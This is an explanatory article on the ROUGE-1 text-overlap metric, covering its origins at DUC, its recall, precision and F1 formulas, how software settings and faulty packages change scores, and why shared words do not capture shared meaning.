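# ROUGE-1: what word overlap measures, and when it rewards long or repetitive text

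## What ROUGE-1 is and how it is calculated

ROUGE-1 is a score between 0 and 1 for machine-generated text. It is based on the number of words that the generated text, called the *candidate*, shares with a *reference*, usually a text that a person wrote for the same input. Researchers use it mostly in automatic summarization, where the candidate is a program's summary of an article and the reference is a human summary of the same article. The "1" means that ROUGE-1 compares single words, or *unigrams*, regardless of the words next to them.

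ROUGE-1 belongs to the ROUGE family of scores, which Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California built as a software package. Later work cites the definitions in Lin's *ROUGE* (2004). ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. It is an "understudy" because the program stands in for a human judge, and "recall-oriented" because of the contests for which Lin designed it.

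### Why summarization needed an automatic score

In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a yearly evaluation of summarization systems, the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC). Research groups ran their systems on the same news articles and submitted the summaries, and NIST's assessors graded them. *DUC in context*, a review of the first six years, reports that participation grew from 15 research groups to more than three dozen.

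The grading was slow and careful. An assessor first wrote a summary of the article, and software split it into short units, each roughly a clause or a sentence. For each unit, the assessor marked every sentence in the system's summary that shared content with it, then judged how much of the unit's meaning those sentences expressed, from none to all. The summary's coverage score was the average over the units. In 2003 assessors did this for 624 headline-length summaries from each of 14 systems, or about 8,700 in total, for one of several tasks.

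Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation modeled on DUC would take over 3,000 hours. That figure probably covers more than grading. Lin and Hovy, in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003), attribute it to Paul Over of NIST, who told them that DUC 2001 and DUC 2002 each took about 3,000 hours, including choosing topics and documents and writing the human summaries. Research groups could not get an evaluation like this every time they changed their systems. Human judges were also not always consistent. In 18% of the single-document data from DUC 2001, the same judge gave the same pair of summaries more than one score.

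Machine translation had the same bottleneck, and a team at IBM had just found a way around it. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and they measured closeness by counting shared words and short phrases. They tested the score on five sets of translations from Chinese, three by commercial systems and two by people. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with ratings by judges who knew only English and 0.96 with ratings by judges who also knew Chinese. A high correlation is easier to get with only five data points, especially when two are human translators well ahead of the machines. Still, BLEU ranked two machine systems of nearly equal quality in the same order as the judges did, and Papineni and colleagues ended by suggesting that others adapt the method to summaries.

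Lin and his colleague Eduard Hovy ran IBM's BLEU script unchanged on the DUC 2001 summaries and got promising but uneven agreement with the assessors. BLEU divides by the length of the candidate, but the DUC assessors had judged how much of the *reference* the candidate covered, so Lin and Hovy then divided by the length of the reference instead. They also tested each phrase length separately, where BLEU combines them, and found that scores based on single words agreed best with the human rankings.

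Lin and Hovy attributed the second result to the fact that most DUC systems built summaries by copying whole sentences from the article. These sentences are already grammatical, and matches on longer phrases mainly reward grammar. Matching longer phrases also favors long names. If the reference has "United States of America", a candidate with the full name gets more credit than one with "United States", although a summary should use the shorter name. The single-word version of Lin and Hovy's score is essentially ROUGE-1.

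### Matching and clipping

ROUGE-1 is based on the number of *matches* between the candidate and the reference. Matches are simple to count unless a word occurs more than once.

Papineni and colleagues illustrate the problem with the candidate translation "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so a naive count gives seven matches out of seven. They fix this with *clipping*, which limits a word's matches to the number of times it occurs in the reference. The reference contains "the" twice, so the candidate gets two matches and a precision of 2/7. Clipping matters even more for recall, because without it the candidate would have seven matches against a six-word reference, giving a recall above 100%.

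Turian, Shen and Melamed (2003), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation*, get the same count using a grid, with the candidate's words along one side and the reference's words along the other. They put a dot wherever the two words are identical, then pick as many dots as possible with no two in the same row or column. Each word therefore matches at most one word in the other text, and the number of matches can't exceed the length of the shorter text.

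Lin's own wording is terser. The 2004 paper defines the match count as the maximum number of units "co-occurring in a candidate summary and a set of reference summaries", without an example of a repeated word. Modern code makes the rule explicit. In the open-source library MMEval, for instance, the program counts each word in both texts, takes the smaller of the two counts, and adds up the results:

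$$m = \sum_{w} \min\big(\text{count of } w \text{ in candidate},\ \text{count of } w \text{ in reference}\big)$$

### Recall, precision and F1

Let *m* be the number of matches, *c* the number of words in the candidate and *r* the number of words in the reference. ROUGE-1 has three scores, calculated from these counts.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{r} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{m}{c} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

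Recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the candidate. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also appear in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that falls closer to the lower one.

Researchers combine precision and recall because either is easy to inflate alone. Turian and colleagues give two extreme examples: a candidate that consists only of the word "the" has perfect precision, and a candidate that contains every word in the dictionary has perfect recall. The harmonic mean penalizes the first candidate much more than an ordinary average does. If a 100-word reference contains "the" once, the one-word candidate has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01. The ordinary average of these is about 0.5, while the harmonic mean is about 0.02.

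F1 also has a simpler form. Putting *m/c* and *m/r* into the formula gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{m}{c} \cdot \frac{m}{r}}{\frac{m}{c} + \frac{m}{r}} = \frac{2m^2/(cr)}{m(c+r)/(cr)} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

This version of the F1 formula is easier to reason with than the usual one. The two texts contain *c + r* words in total, and each match pairs one word from each text, so F1 is the share of all the words that are paired.

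To illustrate the three scores, suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat near the door" (nine words) and the candidate is "the cat sat on the mat" (six words).

| Word | In candidate | In reference | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| near | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| door | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **9** | **6** |

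Recall is 6/9, or 0.67. Precision is 6/6, or 1.0. F1 is 12/15, or 0.80, because all but three of the fifteen words in the two texts ("near", "door" and the third "the") have a match. No six-word candidate could score higher against this reference, since six words can make at most six matches. Replacing "mat" with "rug" in the candidate reduces the matches to five, which lowers recall to 0.56, precision to 0.83 and F1 to 0.67.

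To score a whole system, researchers run this calculation for every text in a test set and average the results.

### Several references

Two people who summarize the same article rarely choose the same words, or even the same facts. Lin noted in the slides for his 2004 talk that everyone has a different idea of a good summary. DUC therefore collected more than one reference summary for each article or set of articles. According to Lin's *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004), it collected three in 2001, two in 2002 and four in 2003.

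The 2004 definition of ROUGE allows for this. In full, for units of *n* words, it reads

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S \in \text{references}} \ \sum_{g \in S} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{S \in \text{references}} \ \sum_{g \in S} \text{Count}(g)}$$

where *g* runs over the units in each reference *S*. With single words and one reference it shrinks to *m/r*. With several references, matches and lengths go into one pool, so a word that three of the four human writers used counts for more than a word that only one of them used. Lin thought this right, since a summary close to the consensus is usually the better one.

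However, the same paper gives a second rule for several references, which is to score the candidate against each one separately and keep the highest score. The software added a step called jackknifing. With four references, it leaves out each one in turn, finds the best score among the remaining three, and averages the four results. If a candidate scores 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 against the four, leaving out the first reference gives 0.40 and leaving out any other gives 0.50, so the final score is 0.475.

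Jackknifing makes the comparison between systems and people fair. At DUC, the only human summaries available were usually the references themselves. It makes no sense to score a reference against itself, so each human summary was scored against the other three. Jackknifing likewise scores a system's summary by its best match among three references instead of four.

### Why the score is "recall-oriented"

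In Lin's definition, the denominator is only the length of the reference. Lin notes that BLEU instead divides by the candidate's length.

Papineni and colleagues avoided recall because they scored each translation against several references at once, and a good translation uses only one of the possible renderings of a word. With "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do" as references, the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more words than any of the references but is a worse translation. They used precision instead and added a penalty for brevity, because precision alone favors very short texts (the two-word candidate "of the" gets a perfect score).

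Summaries can instead run too long, and the original ROUGE-1 has no penalty for this. Lin and Hovy wrote that a summary deserves a bonus if it conveys the same content in fewer words, and noted that DUC 2002 had tried a coverage score adjusted for length. In their own experiments, they set the bonus to 1, so it had no effect.

They could do this because the contest already controlled length. DUC set a target length for every task, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 words for summaries of several articles in 2001, and about 10 words for headlines in 2003. In 2004, the first year DUC used ROUGE, the limits were strict. NIST's *DUC 2004* page sets them at 75 bytes for very short summaries and 665 bytes for short ones. NIST cut off any text over the limit and gave no bonus for shorter summaries, on the grounds that a real application would have a fixed space to fill. Over and Yen's *An Introduction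 to DUC-2004* lists the ROUGE settings, one of which cuts both candidate and reference at the byte limit. ROUGE was the only official measure on four of that year's five tasks.

When summary length is controlled, precision adds almost nothing to recall for ranking systems. If every system's summary of an article has *c* words, precision is *m/c* and recall is *m/r*, with the same *c* and *r* for every system, so the system with the most matches *m* ranks first on recall, precision and F1. The 2004 length limit was in bytes, so word counts were only approximately equal, but they were close enough that recall could rank the systems without rewarding padding.

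Lin did provide for other uses. For some of the ROUGE scores the 2004 paper gives a general F-measure with a weight, β, that sets how much recall counts relative to precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{recall} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall} + \beta^2 \times \text{precision}}$$

When β = 1, the formula gives F1. As β grows, it approaches recall, and Lin set β to a very large number for DUC.

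### Sister scores and present use

Papers usually report ROUGE-1 alongside ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words. Clipping works the same way, and the denominators are numbers of pairs instead of words. In the cat example, all five of the candidate's pairs appear among the reference's eight, so its ROUGE-2 recall is 5/8, or 0.63.

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall form divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-L is 0.75 for "police kill the gunman" and 0.5 for "the gunman kill police", while ROUGE-1 recall is 0.75 for both.

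By 2010 the field expected summarization papers to use ROUGE, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026). It is still common, and *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of recent summarization papers. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) presents a system that writes survey papers and reports all three forms of ROUGE-1 for it. The system's recall was 0.448, compared with 0.419 for an earlier system, and there was no significant difference in precision.

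Many papers give only one of precision, recall and F1. *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026), for example, defines all three but uses only F1. A single ROUGE-1 figure in a recent paper is most likely F1, on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, while one from the DUC years is almost certainly recall.

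## Software settings that change the score

Two people can apply the ROUGE-1 formulas to the same texts and get different scores. Before counting words, a program has to split each text into words, decide which words count as the same, and perhaps leave some out. After scoring, it has to combine the results for many texts, and sometimes for several references. Lin's program, ROUGE-1.5.5, is a Perl script with options for most of these steps. Replacements written by other people often have different defaults.

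By 2014, differences in ROUGE settings had made many published results impossible to compare. In *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, Hong, Conroy and colleagues (2014) looked up the scores of CLASSY 04, the best system in the official DUC 2004 evaluation. On a scale of 0 to 100, its ROUGE-1 recall was 39.1 in one paper, 38.3 in another and 30.8 in a third. A new system with a recall of 38.5 would have appeared better or worse than CLASSY 04 depending on which paper its developers cited.

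Hong and colleagues then collected the summaries that twelve systems had written for the same 50 sets of news articles and rescored them all with the same settings: stemming on, stop words kept, and every summary cut at 100 words. CLASSY 04 scored 37.6. The twelve systems ranged from 35.3 to 39.8, a spread of 4.5 points, while the three published scores for CLASSY 04 alone had a spread of 8.3 points.

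### From raw text to matches

In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) changed one setting at a time and measured how far the score moved. He scored Lead-3, a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences, on about 13,000 CNN and *Daily Mail* news articles, with human-written highlights as references. The starting point was the F1 score from ROUGE-1.5.5 with its default settings, which do not include stemming.

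| Change of setting | Change in ROUGE-1 (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Different English word splitter | less than 0.01 |
| Stemming on | +1.68 |
| Stop words removed | −2.21 |
| Recall-weighted F-score (β = 1.2) instead of F1 | +1.33 |
| Recall instead of F1 | +10.88 |
| Texts cut at 100 words (recall) | −0.07 |
| Texts cut at 75 bytes (recall) | −27.92 |
| *For comparison: average gap between the top five models* | *0.50* |

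**Splitting into words** hardly affects scores for ordinary English but can matter a great deal for other text. Google's package treats everything except the letters a to z and digits as a gap between words, so it finds no words in Khmer or Georgian text. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that Hugging Face's ROUGE, which uses Google's code, can give scores of zero or nearly zero for such scripts unless the user supplies a different splitter. The paper used the splitter from the language model mT5, which cuts words into smaller pieces. ROUGE-1 then counts those pieces, so its score isn't comparable with one based on whole words.

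Hindi has a smaller version of the problem. Its sentences end with a vertical stroke, the danda, and a program that leaves the danda attached to the last word won't match that word with the same word in mid-sentence. Khan, Mohd and colleagues (2026), in *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi?*, compared their own scorer, which leaves the danda attached, with one that strips it. The scores differed by 0.167 on an example they built to trigger the difference, and by an average of 0.0000 on the summaries that three systems wrote for twenty real articles.

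**Lower-casing** makes "Is" and "is" the same word. *ROUGE Score*, a page in Lightning AI's TorchMetrics documentation, gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.75 for the candidate "My name is John" and the reference "Is your name John". Without lower-casing, only "name" and "John" would match and the score would be 0.50. Most Python packages lower-case the text, but js-rouge, a JavaScript package in Chromium's source code, is case-sensitive by default for at least ROUGE-L and the skip-bigram measure ROUGE-S.

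**Stemming** strips word endings, usually with a set of rules called the Porter stemmer, so that "killed" and "kill" match. In Lin's example with the reference "police killed the gunman", it raises the ROUGE-1 recall of "police kill the gunman" from 0.75 to 1. Stemming can never lower the score, because words that matched before still match and the lengths of the two texts stay the same. Grusky suspects that about half of all published ROUGE scores were computed with stemming.

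**Removing stop words** changes both the number of matches and the lengths of the texts. It usually lowers the score, because function words are the easiest to match. In the cat example from the previous section, removing "the" and "on" leaves three words in the candidate and five in the reference, and F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.75. This may or may not bring the score closer to human ratings. The score also depends on which stop word list is used. Google Research's *Python ROUGE Implementation* leaves this option out because the list of about 600 words in Lin's program came from a defunct package, had no clear license, and included entries such as numbers and the names of days and months.

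DUC **cut texts at a length limit** to control for length effects. This does almost nothing when most of the texts are shorter than the limit, as the 100-word result suggests. A 75-byte limit leaves about a dozen words of each text, so the score is in effect for a different summary. A byte limit also doesn't fix the number of words. Hong and colleagues note that DUC's 665-byte limit let systems produce different numbers of words, which noticeably affected recall.

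### Averaging over a test set

Programs normally score each text before averaging, so the average F1 can be lower than the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall, but never higher. In a GitHub thread about two packages, files2rouge gave an average recall of 0.489 and an average precision of 0.290. Their harmonic mean is 0.364, but the average F1 was 0.348. The other package gave an average F1 of 0.335 for the same texts.

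Many programs also use *bootstrapping* to estimate how much the average depends on which texts are in the test set. They draw a new set of the same size from the scores at random, with repeats allowed, calculate its average, and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of these averages is a confidence interval. Khan and colleagues did this for 200 Hindi articles, and Lead-3's ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.228 had an interval from 0.218 to 0.239. That is about one point on either side on the 0–100 scale, or about twice the 0.50-point gap between top models in Grusky's table.

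The CNN and *Daily Mail* test set is much larger, so its intervals are narrower. Comparing two systems text by text also narrows the interval for the difference between them, since both score low on the same articles. But only 6% of the papers in Grusky's review mention a significance test or bootstrapping.

### Several references

With more than one reference, the user also has to choose how to score against them. Lin's 2004 paper gives two rules, the pooled formula and the jackknifed maximum, which can produce different scores. Many recent papers instead report the plain maximum or mean.

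These rules can give very different scores. Suppose a candidate has 40, 40, 30 and 24 matches with references of 80, 100, 100 and 120 words, so its recall is 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, as in the earlier jackknifing example.

| Rule | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|
| Pool all references (134 matches out of 400 words) | 0.335 |
| Mean of the four scores | 0.350 |
| Jackknifed maximum | 0.475 |
| Maximum | 0.500 |

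The maximum also depends on the number of references. Adding a reference can raise it but never lower it, so the same system will tend to score higher on a data set with ten references per article than on one with two.

TorchMetrics and PyTorch's Ignite library use the same option names for different ways of handling several references. "Average" takes the mean of the scores in TorchMetrics but pools the counts in Ignite. "Best" picks the reference with the highest F-score in TorchMetrics and the one with the highest recall in Ignite.

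The practical effect of taking the maximum instead of the average score over several references varies. *SQuALITY* (2022), which introduced a data set of long documents with several summaries each, found the two fairly close for every metric it considered. *References Matter* found the average clearly more stable than the maximum, especially with many references. It repeatedly drew a random set of references for each article, ranked the systems by their scores, and checked how well the rankings agreed. With a single reference, which is all that most data sets have, the ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly to moderately on two of the three data sets. On the news data set SummEval, the maximum ROUGE score needed five to ten references to be as stable as a single-reference BERTScore, which compares word meanings with a neural network.

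Papers often don't say which rule they used. Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, could not exactly reproduce published correlations between ROUGE and human ratings on SummEval. The earlier paper said that it compared each summary with the references, but not whether it used all of them or how it combined the scores. With the same summaries and ratings, Herserant and Guigue got a correlation of 0.30 between ROUGE-1 and relevance ratings, slightly below the published 0.326.

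### What papers leave out

Grusky also checked how often papers give enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. The review started with about 110,000 references to papers from machine learning and language processing venues, and ended with 2,834 papers that calculated ROUGE and 831 accompanying codebases.

Of the papers Grusky reviewed, only 5% listed their ROUGE settings, only 35% cited a software package, and 12% released code with a usable ROUGE evaluation. Grusky counted a paper as reproducible if it cited a package and its settings, cited a package that has no settings, or came with complete evaluation code. By this standard, 20% of the papers were reproducible. Grusky compares this with the 39% of psychology studies that replicated in a well-known project, but that project reran the experiments, while Grusky checked whether papers gave the information needed to reproduce their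 scores.

The missing details matter because stemming alone raises a score by more than three times the average gap between the top five models. When researchers score their own system and a rival with the same program, stemming raises both scores and has little effect on the gap between them. But they often copy the rival's score from its paper. In Grusky's table of leading models, BART has a ROUGE-1 of 44.16 and PEGASUS 44.17, which looks like a tie. According to Grusky, PEGASUS's developers appear to have used stemming and BART's appear not to have. If stemming helps BART about as much as it helps Lead-3, BART was more than a point and a half ahead.

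### Faulty packages, and whether anyone has fixed them

Some differences come from mistakes in the software. Grusky ran 17 replacement packages on the 13,000 Lead-3 summaries and compared every score with the one from ROUGE-1.5.5. All but one package had errors, and 76% of the papers that cited a package, 755 in all, cited a faulty one. Assuming the papers without a citation used faulty packages at the same rate, Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers are affected.

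These totals overstate the problem for ROUGE-1. Of the 755 papers, 221 cite a Microsoft package that calculates only ROUGE-L, and 183 cite Google's, whose ROUGE-1 scores all agreed with the original unless stemming was on. Grusky also counted any difference from the original as an error, so the percentages don't show how large the errors were. But the test covered only one simple system on English news and didn't include multiple references.

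Software errors can change the score by a large amount. One package split the texts into single characters, which raised Lead-3's ROUGE-1 from 40.34 to 73.89 because almost any two English texts share most of their letters. The best real model in Grusky's comparison scored 47.78. Other errors are harder to notice. The Microsoft package uses the β = 1.2 from the table above, apparently because someone confused two of the original program's parameters, and the audio-captioning library aac-metrics still uses that value by default for ROUGE-L. Some packages also ignore repeated words, which matters most for repetitive text.

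Google's *rouge-score* and the separate *rouge* are the replacement packages with the clearest evidence of wide use today. In 2026 DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, lists about 797,000 weekly downloads for *rouge-score* and about 287,000 for *rouge*, though these counts are only a rough guide to use because they include many automated installations. Hugging Face's evaluation library, which researchers commonly use to run ROUGE, calls *rouge-score*, and TorchMetrics imitates it. *OrderSum* (2025) also uses *rouge-score* and notes that earlier studies relied on *pyrouge*, which runs Lin's original script. In Grusky's test, *pyrouge* always stemmed words, even when the user had not asked for it.

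The newest releases of *rouge-score* (July 2022) and *rouge* (July 2021) predate Grusky's tests, so anyone who installs them now gets the same faults.

Google's *rouge-score* package differs only slightly from the original ROUGE program for ROUGE-1 on English text. Without stemming, both should give each text the same score. With stemming, 14% of the scores in Grusky's test differed. The package's bootstrap has no fixed random seed, so an average can change slightly from one run to the next. This affects Hugging Face's default output, the middle value of the bootstrapped F1 scores. Hugging Face's code leaves stemming off by default, while LM-Polygraph, a library that calls the same package, turns it on, so the two give different scores for the same texts.

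The *rouge* package's documentation warns that its results may differ slightly from the official script's, but in Grusky's test 98% of the package's ROUGE-1 scores were different.

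## Why shared words are not shared meaning

Even with a correct package and fully reported settings, ROUGE-1 measures only how many words two texts have in common. It can therefore give a perfect score to two texts with opposite meanings and a score near zero to two texts that mean the same thing.

### Order, negation and synonyms

Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidate is "the gunman killed police". Both contain the same four words, so recall, precision and F1 are all 1.0, even though the candidate is wrong about who died. The other 22 ways of ordering these words also score 1.0, including "gunman the killed police", which is ungrammatical.

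Scores that depend on word order catch some of these errors, as ROUGE-L does in the similar example from the first section. Lin pointed out that ROUGE-2 misses the difference there, because "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-S catches it by counting pairs of words that appear in the same order, with any number of words between them. "The gunman killed police" scores 0.33 on ROUGE-2, 0.50 on ROUGE-L and 0.17 on ROUGE-S. The penalty is smaller in longer texts, since swapping one subject and object in a 100-word summary changes only a few of its word pairs.

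Negation is harder to catch. For example, the reference "The drug did not reduce the risk of heart attack in patients over 65" has 14 words.

| Candidate | Matches | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did reduce the risk of heart attack in patients over 65 | 13 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| The drug did not reduce risk of heart attack in patients over 65 | 13 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Among people older than 65, the medicine failed to make heart attacks less likely | 3 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

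The first candidate, which leaves out "not" and is false, scores the same as the second, which leaves out a "the" and is still accurate, because ROUGE-1 gives every word the same weight. Leaving any one word out of a reference with *r* words gives an F1 of 2(*r* − 1)/(2*r* − 1), which is 0.995 for a 100-word reference. Removing stop words can make this worse, because many stop word lists include "not", and the false candidate would then score 1.0. Errors like these also produce wrong labels when researchers use a ROUGE cutoff to decide whether an answer is correct.

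The third candidate is a faithful paraphrase, and it has by far the lowest score. Its only matches are "the", "heart" and "65". ROUGE-2 doesn't help because it is even stricter, requiring exact matches of consecutive word pairs.

Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) give a longer example in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*. Their reference is a two-sentence summary of the Apollo 11 mission. One candidate repeats most of its phrases but says the astronauts went to Mars and collected "Martian samples". Another states the facts correctly in different words, such as "main goal" for "primary purpose" and "moon rocks" for "lunar samples". The guide gives no scores, but they can be calculated. With the word splitting in Google's package and no stemming, 31 of the false summary's 35 words match, for an F1 of 0.68. In the correct summary, 23 of 46 words match, for an F1 of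 0.45, and 13 of those 23 are function words.

*ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) uses a synonym dictionary so that different words with similar meanings can match. In one example, the reference is a short phone review that praises the "display", and the candidate calls it the "screen". ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.57. It rises to 0.67 when the two words count as a match, and to 0.91 when the program also removes stop words. A dictionary of single words can match "drug" with "medicine" in the table above, but probably not "did not reduce the risk" with "failed to make less likely".

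### The floor for unrelated texts

Function words give unrelated texts a score well above zero. The reference from the first section, "the cat sat on the mat near the door", and the candidate "the price of oil fell on the news from the Gulf" share three uses of "the" and one of "on", which gives an F1 of 0.40. This pair is an extreme case because both sentences are short and use "the" three times, but almost any two English texts of reasonable length will share some function words. Texts on the same subject or in the same style share still more words.

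Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured this floor for open-ended questions in *RECOM*. They took questions posted on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in September 2025, such as "What is the least stressful job?", and had five small open-weight language models answer each one in under 50 words. They dropped every question that any model refused to answer, which left 11,528. The questions had a median of 14 direct replies from Reddit users, which served as the references.

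To get a baseline for answers with unrelated content, they scored each model's answers again after pairing every question with the model's answer to a different question. This keeps the length and style of the answers but breaks the connection in content. The table shows ROUGE-1 F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, for the best-matching reply and averaged over all replies.

| Model | Average words per answer | F1, best-matching reply | F1, average over replies |
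|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 23.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 23.4 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 22.2 | 8.1 |
| *Answers to other questions* | | 15.2 | 4.8 |

Every model scored above the floor, so ROUGE-1 does distinguish answers to the right question from answers to a wrong one. But with the best-matching reply, an answer to a different question gets 60% to 70% of a real answer's score, so a ROUGE-1 of 25 here is better read as 10 points above the floor. The floor also depends on the data and the rule for several references, as the last column shows, so a figure from one data set doesn't carry over to another. Krishnappa and colleagues recommend reporting a random baseline next to every score.

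The scores are much weaker evidence of which model is best. The top and bottom models are 2.9 points apart, while the scores of a single model's answers have a standard deviation of 8 to 15 points. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Qwen2.5-7B is second when only the best-matching reply counts and last when all replies count equally, probably because its answers are short, so they can closely match one short reply but share few words with a typical one.

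The five models may really be about equally good. Krishnappa and colleagues raise this possibility, and three LLM judges (language models that rated the answers) also found only small differences. The test is also limited because the random answers were all off topic, so a score that detected only whether two texts are about the same thing would pass it easily.

### Topic or information

Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, asked whether ROUGE-1 measures anything more than shared topic. In their example, the reference is "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". The candidate "Nadal lost to Federer" gives most of the same information, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" is only on the same topic. Both candidates match the reference only on the two names, so both have a recall of 0.5 with Google's word splitting.

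Deutsch and Roth then looked at real summaries from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC, where 58 systems had summarized 48 sets of about ten news articles. Each set also had four human reference summaries. Using the Pyramid Method, annotators had gone through all the summaries and marked phrases that express the same piece of information. Deutsch and Roth paired up matching words as ROUGE-1 does and checked whether both words in each pair were in phrases with the same mark.

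Deutsch and Roth found that, on average, only 25% of the matches reflected shared information. This is an upper bound, because a repeated word can often be matched in several ways and they chose the matching that gave the highest figure. Shared information accounted for more than half of the score in only about 4% of the summaries.

A second analysis sorted the matches by grammar, using the TAC summaries and summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Function words made up 55% of the matches for TAC and 48% for the news articles. Nouns, verbs, names and other words that indicate the topic made up 71% and 75%, respectively. Matches on a verb together with its subject or object, which Deutsch and Roth took to represent information, made up 2% and 7%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a word can be in more than one group. For example, the "the" in "the trampoline" is both a function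 word and part of a noun phrase.

The 2% figure probably underestimates how much information the texts share. It leaves out facts like the nationality in "the Turkish journalist", and it counts only matches where both texts use the same verb, so "Gavin bounced" and "Gavin was jumping" don't count. The 25% from the annotators' marks is better evidence, since the annotators could recognize the same information in different words.

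ROUGE-1 often ranks systems much as people do, even if it mostly measures topic. Deutsch and Roth found an explanation in the TAC data by recalculating ROUGE-1 using only matches within noun phrases, which show what a summary is about but very little of what happened. Across systems, this score's correlation with human ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the full score. Systems that picked the right topics evidently tended to write better summaries. ROUGE-1 would no longer rank systems well if they all got the topic right and differed only in their facts.

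Newer scores did not clearly do better. BERTScore got only 15% of its total from phrases with the same information. Over individual summaries, METEOR, which accepts synonyms, had a correlation of 0.63 with the annotators' Pyramid scores, compared with 0.59 for ROUGE-1, so allowing synonyms gained little. Its correlation with ROUGE-1 itself was 0.91. QAEval, which Deutsch had helped to develop, was the most promising alternative. It turns the noun phrases of the reference into questions and checks whether a model can answer them from the candidate. It got 42% of its total from shared information, but its correlation with the Pyramid scores was 0.57, slightly below that of ROUGE-1.

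### How much human summaries differ

If ROUGE-1 measured content, good human summaries of the same articles should score high against each other. Schluter (2017) tested this in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, using 30 sets of articles from DUC 2004. One human summary scored against the other three averaged 39.9 out of 100, about the same as the 39.8 that the best of twelve automatic systems got when Hong and colleagues rescored them on DUC 2004 data. The comparison is rough because the two studies didn't use exactly the same articles.

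Schluter also had a program use the references to pick the article sentences that would give the highest ROUGE-1. These extracts scored about 50, ten points higher than a person's summary.

Even a perfect summary can't score 100 when there are several references and a length limit. In one of Schluter's examples, a single reference has around 60 different words after stemming, while all the references for the same articles have 160 between them. Of these, 136 earn only partial credit because some references don't contain them. To score 100, a summary would have to include every writer's wording, and the length limit doesn't leave room for that.

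*References Matter* repeated the test on newer data with more human summaries. It used 100 news articles from SummEval with eleven human summaries each, 48 documents in twelve genres from GUMSum with five summaries each, and 489 news articles from DUC 2004, most with four summaries of up to 75 characters.

For every article, the study scored each human summary against all the others and took the difference between the highest and lowest scores. On SummEval, this difference averaged about 35 ROUGE-1 points for the human summaries and less than 20 for the automatic systems' summaries. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the systems faced a slightly different set of references, but a person's choice of words clearly has a large effect on ROUGE-1. The highlights that CNN and the *Daily Mail* published with the articles normally serve as the references for this data. They scored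 especially low against the ten other human summaries, below almost every automatic system on ROUGE and BLEU.

This matters most when there is only one reference, because a reference by a different writer could have changed the winner. The table shows how unstable the rankings mentioned in the previous section were. Each figure is the average agreement, in Kendall's tau, between rankings based on one randomly chosen reference per article. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

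| | SummEval | GUMSum | DUC 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 100 | 48 | 489 |
| Systems ranked | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT (trained on human ratings) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.51 means two choices of reference put a given pair of systems in the same order about three times out of four. For some choices on SummEval, the two rankings were essentially unrelated (the lowest tau was −0.06).

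On DUC 2004, however, the ROUGE-1 rankings hardly changed. *References Matter* suggests that this is a side effect of the very short summaries. It probably also helped that DUC 2004 had many more articles, which averaged out more of the chance differences between references, and that the four systems were further apart, with ROUGE-1 scores from 37 to 48 compared with 36 to 38 on SummEval. A single reference is therefore less of a problem when the test set is large and the systems' scores are far apart. But averaging doesn't remove a habit that all the references share, such as a newspaper's house style.

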